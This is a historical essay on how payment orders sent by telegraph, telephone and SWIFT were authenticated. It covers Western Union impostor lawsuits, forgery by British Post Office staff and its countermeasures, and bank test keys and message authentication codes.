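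The man who had sent the telegrams was an impostor. He came to the Oakland office for the money with letters addressed to Elmer Kidd and government papers showing Elmer's discharge from the army. The agent asked him about Elmer's personal history, and he answered satisfactorily. His papers were evidence that the army had discharged a man called Elmer Kidd, but they did not show that he was that man. The judges did not describe the father as having supplied any of the agent's questions. Someone who had Elmer's letters and knew where his parents lived might well have learned enough to answer an agent who had never met Elmer.

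The father sued, and a trial judge sitting without a jury found in his favour. The father testified that the agent had never shown him the form and had told him there was nothing to sign, so he had no chance to ask for positive identification. The company's witnesses said the agent had filled it in at the father's request. Western Union argued that the waiver bound him whether or not he knew about it.

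The Alabama Court of Appeals did not decide whether the waiver would have bound a customer who had never seen it. It did not need to, because if the father rejected the form, he could not rely on its offer of stricter identification. The law would then treat the two sides as having an ordinary agreement to send the money, which made the company liable only for negligence. The company's agent had asked questions, looked at documents and seen nothing suspicious. The court followed *Meyer*, reversed the judgment and sent the case back.

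This rule was much more lenient to Western Union than *Price v Neal* had been to anyone who paid a forged bill, because the company could avoid the loss by taking reasonable care. A clerk was less likely to suspect a well-prepared impostor, so the customer was more likely to bear the loss.

### When the company had to pay

Less polished impostors left the company in a weaker position. In the *Marab* case, Saida Abda of Detroit was in New York because immigration officials were holding her daughter on Ellis Island. A man she met at her hotel offered to help, took the telegram she had received about her daughter, and used her name to telegraph John Marab in Detroit for $100. Marab could not read or speak English, so the Western Union clerk completed the order for him and signed his name and the waiver. Under the form's instructions, clerks were to write "Mrs." or "Miss" before a woman's name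 where practicable. The clerk knew this, but left the title out and did not ask whether the payee was a woman.

The New York office therefore expected a man. It made the man who came bring letters from the hotelkeeper and the operator who had sent his telegram, but the operator's letter could show only that he was the person who had asked for the money. He signed the receipt "Sada Abda", said the name could be written two ways, and added "Saida Abda" underneath. The jury found the company negligent, and the Michigan Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

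The impostor in the *Lapenna* case went to Western Union's Indianapolis office and dictated a telegram in Italian. Posing as Alfredo Macchi, he asked Macchi's cousin, Mike Lapenna of Portsmouth, Ohio, for money. Lapenna sent the money to "Alfredo Macch" at 151 South Detroit Street, and the Indianapolis office sent a messenger there with a notice for the payee to bring when he collected it. This could have provided a second check on the payee's identity, but the impostor arrived before the messenger returned, and the office did not wait. A clerk asked him how much he expected and from whom. He answered correctly and pointed out the young woman who had written down his telegram the day before. She confirmed that he had sent it, and the office paid him.

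The Indiana Court of Appeals rejected Western Union's argument that the waiver allowed it to pay anyone its agent actually believed was the payee, even without good reason. The court held that the agent had to take reasonable care in forming that belief, and that the company could not use a contract to escape liability for its own negligence. The judges stressed that the man had given a different name and address from those on the order. The address, which he said was the Spencer House, was much better evidence against him than the name, because he had spelled "Macchi" correctly and the company's clerk had not.

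The Georgia Court of Appeals reached the opposite result in *Gilliam v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1921). The sender had arranged the transfer by telephone, and the company's agent had signed the form, including the waiver, in the sender's name. The court held that the agent had signed on the sender's behalf, so the waiver was binding. It also found no negligence, because the man who collected the money had a letter addressed to the payee and knew the amount and the sender's name and address. However, an impostor could have known the amount and the sender's details if he had sent the request for money himself.

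### Paying for a stricter check

L. N. Goodman of Starkville, Mississippi, did sign for positive identification. He had dealt by mail with a broker called W. M. Steward but had never met him or heard his voice. In early 1928 someone in Houston offered him cheap oil shares by telephone and telegraph. Goodman sent Steward three transfers totalling $3,600 but received no shares. At first he thought Steward had cheated him, but Steward later testified that he knew nothing about the deal and received none of the money.

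The Mississippi Supreme Court described the $2,000 payment in *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Goodman* (1933). A man named Berne asked for the money at a Houston office. The manager, Miss Ellison, said that Steward would have to be identified, and the next day Berne brought in a man he called Steward. Ellison did not take Berne's word for it and sent both men to a bank two doors away with an identification form. The bank's vice-president, Doherty, had reasons to distrust Berne. He crossed out "For identification only", watched the supposed Steward write his name, and signed as a witness to the signature. Ellison then paid.

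Doherty had vouched only that someone had written a name, which Ellison could have seen for herself. She could have learned why he had changed the form with one telephone call to the bank. Under the company's own rules, an introduction by someone the clerk knew was not enough to identify a payee. The Mississippi Supreme Court held that Western Union bore the risk of paying the wrong person, and upheld the jury's verdicts for the full amounts. The judges noted that Goodman had apparently paid extra for identification because he could not identify the payee himself.

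Western Union had argued that it did what Goodman intended because it paid the man he had spoken to on the telephone. A similar argument had succeeded in Texas. A stranger opened an account at a bank in Burkburnett by depositing two cheques payable to Joe Spinks. He later telegraphed the bank from Mexia for $650 and asked it to waive identification. The bank refused, but Western Union paid him after he was identified in Mexia. The bank then had to pay the real Joe Spinks, and it sued Western Union.

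In *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. American State Bank of Burkburnett* (1925), the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas ruled against the bank. The signatures on the telegram and the receipt matched the one on the bank's own card, so the money seemed to have reached the man who had opened the account. The authentication worked, but the bank had failed to identify its customer correctly on the first day, and a matching signature could not fix that. Goodman, by contrast, already knew of a real Steward from their letters and had paid to make sure the money reached him.

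### The test question today

Western Union still uses test questions in some places, but it warns customers not to rely on them for protection. Its Canadian *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that they are for emergencies in which the receiver has no identification, for example because it was stolen. In many locations the company will pay someone who shows proper identification even if he cannot answer the question. A question adds protection only if the receiver must both answer it and show identification, because an answer that can replace identification gives an impostor another way to get the money. Under Western Union's US *Online Money Transfer Terms & Conditions*, the receiver may have to show identification, answer a test question or do both, depending on the destination, but the terms warn that test questions "are not an additional security feature".

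## Why did the British Post Office secure telegraph money orders and then relax the rules?

Most of the impostors who cheated Western Union were outsiders who fooled a clerk at the counter. The British Post Office, which began sending money by telegraph in 1889, worried more about its own telegraphists, who could write a false order to pay and slip it in among the real ones, as several did. By the end of 1896 it had checks that made this hard to do without getting caught. In 1905 it withdrew the most effective check, which was to telegraph the office named on an order and confirm that it had issued the order. Dickinson reconstructed the case from the Post Office's internal files, in which the officials who investigated fraud and those who ran the service argued about this check for years. The files cover only the frauds that somebody noticed.

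### Paying first and checking later

When the Post Office proposed a trial of telegraph money orders in July 1888, the Treasury's Financial Secretary replied that he could not approve it unless its conditions "absolutely" ruled out fraud. By March 1889 he had relented, partly because similar services in the colonies had given little trouble. The Treasury now asked only for a fee high enough to cover the Post Office's losses to fraud, though nobody knew how large they would be. Hansard shows that Heaton, the MP who later campaigned against blank postal orders, was meanwhile asking in the Commons why Britain still lacked a service that the Continent and the Australian colonies had. According to Hansard, the service was to open "by way of experiment" at certain offices on 2 September 1889.

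The London Gazette's *Regulations as to Telegraph Money Orders*, from March 1892, set out the procedure. The customer filled in a form, wrote "By Telegraph" on it and handed over the money. The clerk then telegraphed the paying office with the order's number, the names of the sender and the payee, and the amount in words. The payee went to that office, satisfied the postmaster that he was the right person, and signed a receipt.

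Post Office staff wrote the telegram on a new form at each stage. Staff at the issuing office used an A form. Most messages then passed through at least one transmitting office, where one telegraphist took the message down on a B form and handed it to another, who sent it on. At the paying office, a telegraphist wrote it out on a C form, which went to the counter.

The issuing office also posted an ordinary money order advice to the paying office. With a postal money order, the paying office waited for this advice before it paid. Waiting would have made the telegram pointless, so with a telegraph order the office paid at once and used the advice to check afterwards that the order was genuine. The advice could therefore expose a forgery only after the forger had been paid. Under rules issued in February 1890, a postmaster who did not receive the advice had to report this, by telegram if the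 order was for more than £1.

An insider could forge a telegraph money order in several ways. He could leave a false B form in the pile at a transmitting office, where an honest telegraphist would send it on. He could slip a false C form among the genuine ones at the paying office, and it would reach the counter without having gone over the wire. Or he could signal a false message himself. Offices did repeat each telegram back along the line, but only to check that they had copied it correctly. A message that started partway along the route would pass this check, because nobody confirmed it with the office where it had supposedly begun.

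### Bryant and Davies

More than two years passed before anyone reported a fraud. On 3 November 1891 Samuel Bryant, a telegraphist from the Central Telegraph Office in London, was working in Dover when he handled a genuine order from Canterbury to Folkestone. Back in London on 9 November, he filled in a B form for an order from Canterbury to Borough High Street in London, using the genuine order's number but inventing the sender and amount. He put the form among some press messages, and an unsuspecting colleague sent it on. Bryant then destroyed the form, went to Borough High Street and collected the money under a false name.

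The missing postal advice should have exposed Bryant the next day. But the Borough High Street office did not report that it was missing, and a clerk at the Money Order Office, described in the files as "slack", did not tell his supervisors that anything was wrong. The Confidential Enquiry Branch, the Post Office's detectives, heard about the fraud eight days after it happened. Bryant pleaded guilty to forgery and lost his job.

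Bryant's use of an old number shows how little protection the numbers gave. Edgar, an operator at the Central Telegraph Office in Melbourne, complained in August 1892 that anyone at an intermediate station who overheard a telegraph order knew the next number. He proposed adding letters to each number, from lists that only the postmaster and the head office would hold. The letters would have been a shared secret, which a forger would have had to guess.

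The British Post Office relied on supervisors instead. From March 1892, a supervising officer at each transmitting office had to sign the B form before anyone could send the message on. This rule addressed almost exactly the method Bryant had used, and left procedures at the paying office unchanged.

Officials had also considered having the paying office ask the issuing office whether an order was genuine. The travelling clerk who investigated the case had pointed out that the existing repetition would be a much better safeguard if it went all the way back to the issuing office. The Post Office decided that one fraud did not justify the trouble. Yet its regulations that spring already allowed such a check for another purpose. According to The London Gazette, a payee whose telegram had not arrived could have the postmaster telegraph the issuing office to ask whether it had authorised the payment.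 That office had to reply by telegraph, and the payee paid for both messages unless the Post Office had been at fault.

The next forgery took place at the paying office. On 23 August 1892 David Davies, a sorting clerk and telegraphist at Swansea, wrote a C form for an order from "Thomas Harries" to "D. D. Davies" and left it with the others. A messenger carried it to the counter, where Davies collected the money. This time the check against the posted advice worked. When no advice had arrived by the next morning, Swansea reported that it was missing, and the investigators recognised Davies's handwriting on the form.

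Phillips, the director of the Confidential Enquiry Branch, now asked for a confirming telegram to the issuing office, a supervisor's signature at every stage, and faster reports to his branch. He accepted that there had been only two frauds in three years, but warned that it took "time for the possibilities of fraud to suggest themselves to the dishonest". Hanley, who ran the Money Order Office, thought two small losses did not justify the telegrams. He welcomed more signatures, which delayed hardly anyone, and a Post Office circular of 17 January 1893 extended the signature requirement to paying offices.

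That November a committee on the Money Order Office's work recommended lower fees. It reasoned that the Post Office had set them high to cover an unknown amount of fraud, and that only two cases had come to light. The Post Office reduced the fees, which made the service more useful to honest customers but also removed part of the reserve that the Treasury had wanted.

### Forging the supervisor

In October 1894 a group of current and former employees forged three telegrams for £25 each. The Post Office limited each telegraph order to £10, but the regulations in The London Gazette let one telegram cover up to £50 in orders to the same payee, so a forger could obtain five times the single-order limit with one telegram.

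Two members of the group, Sturman and Record, were on duty when the blank B and C forms disappeared. Cooper filled in the forms because he did not work at the Central Telegraph Office and nobody there would know his writing. Sturman forged a supervisor's signature on the back of each one. Record brought them into the building, and he and another employee put them where telegraphists and counter clerks would pick them up. The real supervisors saw that a colleague had apparently approved the forms at an earlier stage, and added their own signatures. The investigators never identified who collected the money.

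The signatures had made matters worse in one way, because a forged one convinced honest supervisors that someone else had already checked. The posted advice also failed, because the paying office again ignored that it was missing. The Money Order Office discovered the fraud only when it went through its accounts.

This alarmed the committee that had recently recommended cheaper orders. In February 1895 it reported that nothing stopped someone from forging "a number of such telegrams for £50 each", and that the culprits would be extremely hard to find. It recommended that the paying office confirm every telegram for £10 or more with the issuing office before paying. These made up 11.3 per cent of all such telegrams, and the committee accepted that their payees would have to wait.

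The Post Office had still not acted on this when another group struck. Between 23 July and 21 August 1895, Alltree, Taylor, Wilkinson and others, only some of them staff, cashed forged orders at several offices in what officials called the Manchester frauds. Late reports hampered the investigators again. They solved the case because the group had asked another telegraphist to help and he reported them.

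On 23 August Phillips urged his superiors to introduce the confirming telegram immediately for orders of £5 or more. He worried that other dishonest employees would learn from the coming trial where the system was weak. Four days later a circular introduced the confirming telegram for orders of £10 or more, nearly four years after the Post Office first rejected the idea. When the paying office received a telegram for that much, it had to send a message to the issuing office to verify the amount and wait for a reply before paying.

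On 26 October 1896, the Post Office added a further check that did not depend on postmasters noticing a missing letter. Each paying office now sent its paid telegrams to a central office the same day. Clerks there compared each telegram's serial number with the number the issuing office had reached, and reported any mismatch to the investigators. This check would probably have exposed Bryant's fraud the next day, because his serial number was six days old, but it would not have recovered the money.

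### What the confirming telegram stopped

For about five years after August 1895, the files record no successful forgery of £10 or more. In July 1898 a telegraph clerk called Sisley signalled false orders for £7 and £8 from the instrument he was working. These sums were too small to require a confirming telegram, and there was no form for a supervisor to sign. Both orders would have needed confirmation at the £5 threshold Phillips had wanted. Officials were not very worried, because only the person at that instrument could have sent the messages, so they easily identified Sisley.

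On 31 December 1898 a man called White, who was in charge at the Kilburn High Road sub-office, tried to take £20 by signalling a false order while he was alone there. The fraud failed because the paying office asked Kilburn to confirm the order and White, by a "lucky accident" according to the files, was no longer alone when the query came. If he had still been alone, he could have confirmed his own forgery.

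Phillips's branch conceded that an employee willing to be identified could get past the rules, as White, who planned to run away at once, very nearly did. The branch wanted the confirming telegram to stop forgers who meant to keep their jobs and forge again. Such a forger had to make his message appear to come from another office, and that office would answer that it had issued no such order. This check would have stopped the gangs of 1894 and 1895.

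### The case for paying faster

By January 1897 the Telegraph Branch was asking whether the confirming telegrams were driving customers away. A telegraph order cost more than a postal one, and customers chose it only because it was faster. If the payee had to wait at the counter while two offices exchanged messages, the order lost some of the speed the sender had paid for.

The service branches also argued that a private company would treat fraud as a cost of doing business and charge enough to cover it, much as the Treasury had suggested in 1889. By 1899 Manson, Hanley's successor at the Money Order Office, wanted to exempt orders for exactly £10 and to let postmasters who knew the payee well pay without waiting for the reply.

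Phillips replied that the absence of fraud was the reason to keep the check. He opposed leaving it to the postmaster's discretion. An officer who took the prescribed precautions was not liable for a wrong payment, and he argued that this made sense only if the precautions were the same for everyone. He accepted that any large financial business would lose something to fraud, but he predicted that without the rule, fraud would return on a scale that "might even be gigantic". He added that investigations and trials were also expensive.

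The service branches counted past cases of fraud and found few. Phillips thought a low count under strict rules showed little about what would happen under looser ones, because he expected a dishonest employee to study the rules and look for the largest sum he could take with the least risk. Phillips had the better argument, but he could not say how much fraud the check was preventing, while the service branches could count the customers it delayed.

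The service branches gradually got their way. In May 1900 a circular reduced the number of signatures that large offices needed. On 18 September another required a confirming telegram only for sums over £10, instead of £10 and above. Since a single order was still limited to £10, this exempted all single orders and left the check only on telegrams that combined several. In 1902 the Post Office raised the limit on an order to £40, so single orders over £10 now needed the check.

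The investigators also lost control over how quickly they heard about suspicious payments. In December 1898 the Post Office had told offices to report apparent frauds straight to the investigators. In August 1901 the Postmaster General reversed this because he thought the other branches should decide which cases deserved an investigation. A report now went to the Secretary's office and through one or two branches before it reached an investigator.

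In May 1903, Gates of the Telegraph Branch brought the argument to a head by proposing to speed up the reports and abolish the confirming telegrams. He thought the delay in reporting was foolish, and wrote that the fear that followed the Manchester frauds could "no longer be justified". By his figures, staff who forged these telegrams had cost the taxpayer £163 between 1889 and 1902, roughly £12 a year, and nothing from 1899 to 1902.

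The Post Office tolerated much larger losses elsewhere. In 1904 its savings bank lost £103 12s 8d to fraudulent withdrawals by telegraph and return of post, out of £901,984 that depositors withdrew by those methods. That was nearly two-thirds of what forged telegraph orders had cost in thirteen years. Lord Stanley, the Postmaster General, told Parliament that the savings bank's precautions worked "very satisfactorily" (Hansard, 1905). If losing £103 a year was satisfactory, it was hard to justify delaying thousands of customers to save an average of £12 a year. However, Gates's case was weakened by the fact that the confirming telegram had been in use for more than half of those thirteen years and might have kept the losses low.

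In 1905 the Post Office withdrew it, but kept the power to bring it back by special instruction if the risk grew. Staff were to check anything that looked suspicious, preferably by telephone.

### The German rule

In Germany, the Post Office had seen another way to protect these payments. The Treasury had been unwilling in 1892 to authorise telegraph orders between Britain and other countries, the Postmaster General told the Commons in 1895 (Hansard). When the Post Office returned to the idea, it sent Wickham, the Assistant Controller of the Money Order Office, to study Germany's system. He reported in March 1898 that he had found no "frauds by fictitious telegrams" there.

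German law allowed payment only to the payee in person or to someone with proper authority to act for him. If the paying officer did not know the payee, the payee had to show an officially authenticated document or bring someone the officer knew to vouch for him. Anyone who vouched for the wrong person was liable, and so was any officer who paid the wrong person. Wickham thought these rules kept the German system secure.

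The German checks applied when the money was paid out, so Bryant could still have sent the same forged telegram there. But to collect the money, he would have needed papers in the name he had invented, or a local person willing to risk his own money vouching for that name. A forger could have made the order payable to a real accomplice with real papers, but detectives would then have had a name. British regulations required only evidence "to the satisfaction of the Postmaster", and an officer who followed the prescribed steps was protected if he turned out to be wrong.

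Wickham's account is that of a single visitor, and German forgers may have gone unnoticed. Still, the Post Office believed him enough to open an exchange with Germany in October 1898, with the two countries sharing the cost of any fraud. It considered having London and Germany confirm the number of orders exchanged each day, but decided to wait until this proved necessary. The first recorded fraud on the international service came in April 1910, with an order supposedly from France. Britain and France corresponded about it for two months, and the investigators still had no clear clue to who had done it.

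After 1905 Britain moved some way towards the German rule on liability but did not adopt the German rule on identity. The Post Office fined employees whose carelessness had allowed a fraud, and told staff to verify the identity of people who came to collect telegraph orders. But it gave them only general guidance on what counted as proof. A German officer could be sure he had done enough once he had seen the right document, while a British one had to use his judgement and might be fined if the payee turned out to be a thief.

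### Did the frauds come back?

The files record several telegraph order frauds from 1907 onward. In May of that year, investigators found that a sub-postmaster in Ireland had taken £367 in four days, more than twice the total recorded loss from 1889 to 1902. He returned the money to avoid prosecution. In August, a counter clerk at Mansfield made up orders that had never been telegraphed, paid them, and hid them with false entries in the office accounts. In later cases, employees used fake rubber stamps in place of a supervisor's approval, or intercepted genuine orders and changed the amount or the payee.

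The timing of the later frauds is weak evidence that Phillips was right, because many of them would have got past the old rules. The Mansfield clerk worked at the counter that was supposed to send the confirming telegram, and could have left it unsent or invented a reply. A sub-postmaster who ran his own office could have done the same, or answered a query about his own false orders, as White might have done. Some employees committed fraud without forging an order. By 1913 the files included a telegraphist who sent telegrams in another person's name asking people for money. The victims then bought genuine orders, which any issuing office would have confirmed.

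Other frauds succeeded because staff broke rules that were still in force. In January 1905, about a month before officials drafted the new rules, somebody let a stranger into an instrument room, where he telegraphed a false order for £35. The Post Office also blamed the sub-postmaster and the clerk at the receiving end, because the order had an oddly high number and had been telegraphed from an office no more than two miles away.

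The comparison also doesn't account for the number or size of orders. Customers sent more orders as the service grew, and after 1902 each order could be four times as large, so losses would probably have risen under the old rules too. Similar trouble appeared in 1907 in Melbourne, where London's decision did not apply. Auckland Star's *Post Office Frauds* (1907) reported that someone there had used false advices made inside the office to obtain £60 to £80. The department's secretary said people had "always" regarded telegraph money orders as dangerous, although Treasury officials had taken comfort from the colonies in 1889.

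The best evidence for Phillips's side came from his successors. In July 1925 the Investigation Branch, as the detectives were by then called, sorted the known methods into five groups. An employee could signal a false order without a form, forge a form, alter a genuine message before sending it, or change the form of a genuine order into a different order afterwards. The branch thought the confirming telegram would have prevented most of these frauds. It also admitted that the telegram was slow and cumbersome, and that the Postmaster General was unlikely to accept it while losses were fairly small. The gigantic fraud Phillips had predicted had not happened, and the Post Office limited its losses partly by recovering money from dishonest employees' wages and fining careless ones.

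The remaining method was to telephone a false order to the paying office. When every order travelled over telegraph circuits, a forger needed access to a Post Office instrument or its paperwork. By 1925 offices were passing many telegrams to each other by telephone, and the clerk who took one down could judge the sender only by voice. Anyone who knew the standard wording could ring from a public call office or a private house and pretend to be a colleague. Three of the five most recent series of forgeries had used this method. The known culprits were all current or former employees, but the branch warned of very serious losses once other criminals learned of the method.

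Clerks could also have used the telephone to guard against false orders. By ringing the issuing office themselves, they would have chosen whom they were talking to, which they could not do when answering a call. The Investigation Branch asked for some form of compulsory confirmation, with the details to depend on the likely losses and the expense, but the Post Office declined to act for the time being. In 1957 a former employee obtained £1,300 by telephoning false orders to its paying offices.

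## How did banks authenticate payment orders sent by wire?

A British post office that doubted a telegraph money order could check with the issuing office for the price of a short telegram. Checking was more expensive for banks separated by an ocean. In 1866 a twenty-word transatlantic telegram cost $100, according to Bellovin's study of telegraph codes, *Compression, Correction, Confidentiality, and Comprehension*. A bank could avoid this expense if the order itself identified its sender. Banks tried secret words, then sums of secret numbers, and finally codes that computers calculated. Each method made orders harder to forge, but none could show that the person using the secret had permission to use it.

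### What codebooks could not prove

Businesses cut the cost of telegrams with codebooks, which replaced phrases with single words. In an 1896 code for travellers, "gullible" meant that customs had seized the sender's baggage. A forger could buy the book for $5 and write in the code as well as anyone else.

Codes also made small mistakes more serious. In a case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1894, a man called Primrose had telegraphed his agent the word "bay", which meant "I have bought" in their private code. It arrived as "buy". The agent took this as an instruction to buy wool, and Primrose lost $20,000. Some later codebooks added a check digit or letter, which the sender calculated from the figures in the message and the recipient recalculated. This caught many accidental changes but gave no protection against forgery, because anyone with the book could calculate the correct one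 for a false message.

Some correspondents disguised their messages by agreeing on a secret number, the key, and replacing each word with the one that many places later in the codebook. In an 1892 code for railway unions, a key of three turned "struggle" into "production". An outsider without the key could hardly write a message that decoded into sense, so a secret code gave some evidence of who had sent it. But most of these schemes were simple, and everyone who coded or decoded the telegrams had to know the secret.

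Wells Fargo began sending money by telegraph in 1864 without a cipher, and by the 1870s it was enciphering every such order. It told its agents to keep the cipher book locked up, but a dishonest agent could still have used it to write a false order. The US Federal Reserve's 1921 codebook was not designed to authenticate messages. According to Bellovin's *Financial Cryptography in the Telegraph Era*, banks had to add separate test words.

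### Test words

A test word was a secret word that the sender put in a telegram to show it was genuine. The earliest telegraph example in Bellovin's *Frank Miller* comes from an 1876 book by Robert Slater, the secretary of a transatlantic telegraph company. Slater suggested that correspondents take their test words from an agreed text. If they used the words of a sentence in order, the recipient could tell from a skipped word that a telegram had gone missing.

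Frank Miller, a Sacramento banker, published another scheme in 1882. The two banks shared a list of irregular "shift-numbers" and a list of 100 test words. The sender took the next unused shift-number and used its last two digits to find the test word to send. For 483, one of Miller's sample numbers, that would be word 83. The recipient looked up the same number and checked the word, and both banks crossed the number off. A thief who copied the test word from one telegram could rarely reuse it in the next, because the next number usually led to a different word. Miller's codebook also let people identify themselves by their mother's maiden name.

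However, the test word did not depend on the telegram's contents. An operator handling a genuine order for $500 could change the amount to $5,000, or put in another payee, and send it on with the same test word. Bellovin found no sign that Miller had thought of this. Slater had already warned that a servant carrying a telegram to the office could swap it for one of his own, "certified by his master's test". He offered versions of his test that also protected details such as the date and the number of words. A test covering only those two would still miss a change from "five" to "nine".

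The sender and receiver would also lose their shared place in Miller's lists if telegrams arrived in the wrong order, which happened when an urgent message overtook a cheap overnight one. Bellovin doubts that anyone used the shift-numbers, but test words became routine. Censors in the First World War had rules for letting them through, and a 1921 banking textbook explained how a bank's special department added and checked them.

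### Adding up a test key

Banks tied the test to the message by calculating a number, called a test key, from secret numbers that stood for details of the payment. The University of Edinburgh's lecture slides *Banking and Payment Security I* give the example of an order for £376,000 with the test 71+29+54+53. The slide prints the total as 208, but the correct total is 207. The same mistake by a clerk would have made a genuine order fail its test.

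The slide does not explain what each number stands for. Suppose that they represent the digits of the amount, and that the two banks have also agreed on secret numbers for each date and currency. With invented numbers for those two, the calculation looks like this:

| Part of the order | Secret number |
|---|---|
| Date | 18 |
| Currency (sterling) | 40 |
| Millions: 0 | 53 |
| Hundred thousands: 3 | 54 |
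| Ten thousands: 7 | 29 |
| Thousands: 6 | 71 |
| **Test key** | **265** |

The clerk at the receiving bank looks up the same numbers in his own copy of the tables and adds them again. If someone along the line has changed £376,000 to £976,000, the clerk will add the secret number for a nine instead of 54, and his total will almost certainly not be 265. The total will usually also be wrong if someone has changed pounds to dollars or resent an old telegram with a new date.

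This sum doesn't include the payee, so a forger could change only the payee's name to his own and the test would still be 265. The sum also leaves out anything below a thousand pounds, so he could change £376,000 to £376,999. The same telegram sent twice in one day would pass both times, unless the banks included a number that changed with each message. If they used one table for every digit instead of a separate column for each position, £763,000 would have the same test as £376,000, because the order of the numbers doesn't affect the total.

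The tests also leaked information about the secret numbers. Suppose a telegraph operator sees two sterling orders on the same day, one for £376,000 with the test 265 and another for £476,000 with the test 278. He can then tell that a four in that position adds 13 more to the test than a three. A week later he sees another order for £376,000, with the test 251 because the date is different. He can change the amount to £476,000 and the test to 264, and the forged order will pass, even though he doesn't know any of the secret numbers. Anderson's *Banking and Bookkeeping* (2020), a chapter of a security textbook, says that someone who watched enough transactions could gradually work out the secrets of most test-key systems. Yet the Edinburgh slides mention only one known attempt to exploit the weakness.

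Bank staff did not need to deduce the test tables, because they had access to them. Banks kept the tables in a safe, and two clerks sat together to calculate and check each test. According to Anderson, little stopped the clerks from also calculating tests for unauthorised orders while the tables were out.

### The right code from the wrong person

By the 1970s, American banks were also ordering transfers by telephone. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, described how it authenticated these calls in a 1978 circular, *Emphasis on Member Bank Utilization of Verification Service*. The bank gave its regular users lists of code words, and each request had to include the next unused word. If the caller gave the wrong word, the two banks had to confirm the request again by telephone.

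This was close to Miller's scheme of 96 years earlier, and the code word again did not depend on the amount or the payee. That was less of a risk by telephone, because there was no operator copying out the message who could change it. Banks still had to keep the words secret, and the circular advised them to show the list only to staff authorized to transfer money.

The list helped the Dallas Fed recognise its member banks, but the banks also had to recognise the Fed when it telephoned to say it had credited them with money. Because criminals elsewhere in the country had recently attempted fraudulent transfers, the circular urged banks to ring the Fed back and check, especially if the money was for a third party. A bank that acted on a call took the risk that it was false. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York issued its own warning on 5 October 1978.

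Twenty days later, Stanley Rifkin stole $10.2 million from Security Pacific National Bank in Los Angeles. Rifkin was a computer consultant, known at the bank because one of his clients serviced its computers. According to the FBI's account, reported in Time's *The Ultimate Heist* soon after his arrest, he talked his way into the wire transfer room, learned the day's secret codes and left. Later that day he telephoned the room as "Mike Hansen" of the bank's international division, gave the codes and ordered the money sent to an account in New York. The bank, which made about 1,500 transfers a day, noticed nothing unusual and learned of the theft from the FBI eight days later.

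The bank changed its codes every day, which would have stopped a thief with an old code, but Rifkin used his within hours. The code showed only that the caller knew it, but the staff took this as evidence that he worked for the bank and had authority to move $10.2 million. A call back to the international division would probably have exposed him, since he had made up the name Hansen.

A second false message helped Rifkin spend the money. A man calling himself Nelson, of Security Pacific, assured a Soviet diamond firm's Geneva office that the company buying its diamonds could pay, and the firm sold $8.1 million worth. The bank recovered about $2 million, and Time wrote that it might make a profit of nearly $5 million by selling the diamonds.

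### SWIFT

Banks were already building a replacement for test keys, though mainly for other reasons. By then, most of them sent international orders by telex, a network of teleprinters on which subscribers typed messages to each other. An international payment often took more than ten telexes (Scott and Zachariadis, 2012, *Origins and Development of SWIFT, 1973–2009*), and each bank worded its instructions as it liked. Staff typed each payment at least three times: into the paying bank's computer, the telex machine, and the receiving bank's computer. Anderson says that the resulting errors were a much bigger problem than fraud.

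In 1971, 68 banks in 11 countries sponsored two studies of a shared network. On 3 May 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, or SWIFT, as a cooperative based in Brussels. It carried its first message in May 1977. SWIFT sends instructions, and the banks move the money by adjusting the accounts they hold with each other.

Scott and Zachariadis stress the alarm that Citibank caused by pressing other banks to adopt its message format. In *Moving Money*, Schenk (2024) uses bank archives to show that European banks had at least three plans for a network under way by 1969, well before Citibank's challenge, which makes it hard to see Citibank as the original cause. Fraud is not the main motive in either account.

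SWIFT was a closed network, but membership did not guarantee that a bank was honest. Schenk notes that two founding members, Herstatt Bank and Franklin National Bank, collapsed because of foreign exchange fraud.

The banks' computers used message authentication codes instead of test keys. These codes were calculated from the text of the message, so an operator could no longer change the payee's name without detection, as he could have with the test key for £376,000.

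Each pair of banks had its own secret key for calculating the codes. When two banks began doing business, the senior managers who had negotiated the relationship each delivered one part of the key to the other, in person or by post to his home. A thief who read one manager's post would get only that part of the key. The banks did not use the key until both had confirmed that the parts had arrived safely.

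The banks kept their keys secret from SWIFT so that its staff could not forge payments. Van Auseloos (1990), who worked for SWIFT, wrote in *Technical Security* that this secrecy also meant nobody else could check whether a bank ever changed its keys. Van Auseloos challenged cryptographers to find a calculation that would take the codes on two messages and reveal only whether the same key had produced both. With such a calculation, an auditor could catch a bank that had kept one key for years, without learning the key.

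A shared key could not prove which bank had written a message, and SWIFT designed its system before digital signatures were invented, so it relied on records instead. SWIFT logged each message, as did regional processing centres in the sender's and recipient's countries, which were generally run by different firms. A banker who wanted to deny sending an order would have had to corrupt several sets of records in different places. Anderson adds that judges find logs easier to understand than cryptography.

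Inside the bank, one person usually entered a payment, a second checked it and a third released it. The checker could change the payee and the amount, so Anderson counts this as control by two people, not three. Staff also compared payments with account statements daily, which should have exposed a false order by the next working day.

The members still had to decide who paid when something went wrong. In February 1979, after disputes over interest lost to late payments, they adopted rules on where and under which law to bring a claim, how much care each bank owed, how much it could recover, and when payments were due. By the time Van Auseloos wrote, a contract set the limits of each party's responsibility, and SWIFT's Chief Inspector ruled on claims. Van Auseloos acknowledged that when a problem cost too much to prevent or detect, each party would try to shift the responsibility to another.

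Nobody reported an outside fraud against SWIFT's system itself in its first twenty years, though its authentication method had a flaw. SWIFT tried to keep the method secret, but people worked out that it was in an international standard, and researchers published an attack. The attack required more than 100,000 messages to recover one key, which was impractical on a closed network, so the banks had time to change the method. In the mid-1990s SWIFT began using public-key cryptography to share the keys, and added digital signatures. Banks then had to trust a central authority to say which key belonged to which bank, and a false certificate could have let someone impersonate a member.

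### Why test keys lasted

SWIFT was carrying more than 120,000 messages a day by February 1979, but telex remained in use. By October 1985 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had moved only about 40 per cent of its telex traffic to SWIFT. Schenk also found that supplier problems meant the New York Fed did not yet have a working SWIFT system, and that the Bank of England was still running telex alongside SWIFT in 1989. According to the University of Edinburgh slides, test keys remained in use for many years after better technology was available.

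One reason is that a bank could not switch alone. If a correspondent had not joined SWIFT, both banks had to keep their test tables. In 1972, central bankers worried that equipment and subscriptions would cost smaller banks too much compared with telex.

SWIFT's designers had also made its messages look much like telexes. A bank could prepare an order once and let its software send it by whichever route the recipient used. This helped SWIFT grow when it had few members, but it also made telex easy to keep. If only one person had tried to exploit the weakness in test keys, a bank could not expect to save much in fraud losses by replacing them. But a bank that accepted orders by both routes was only as safe as the weaker one.

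### Genuine messages, false orders

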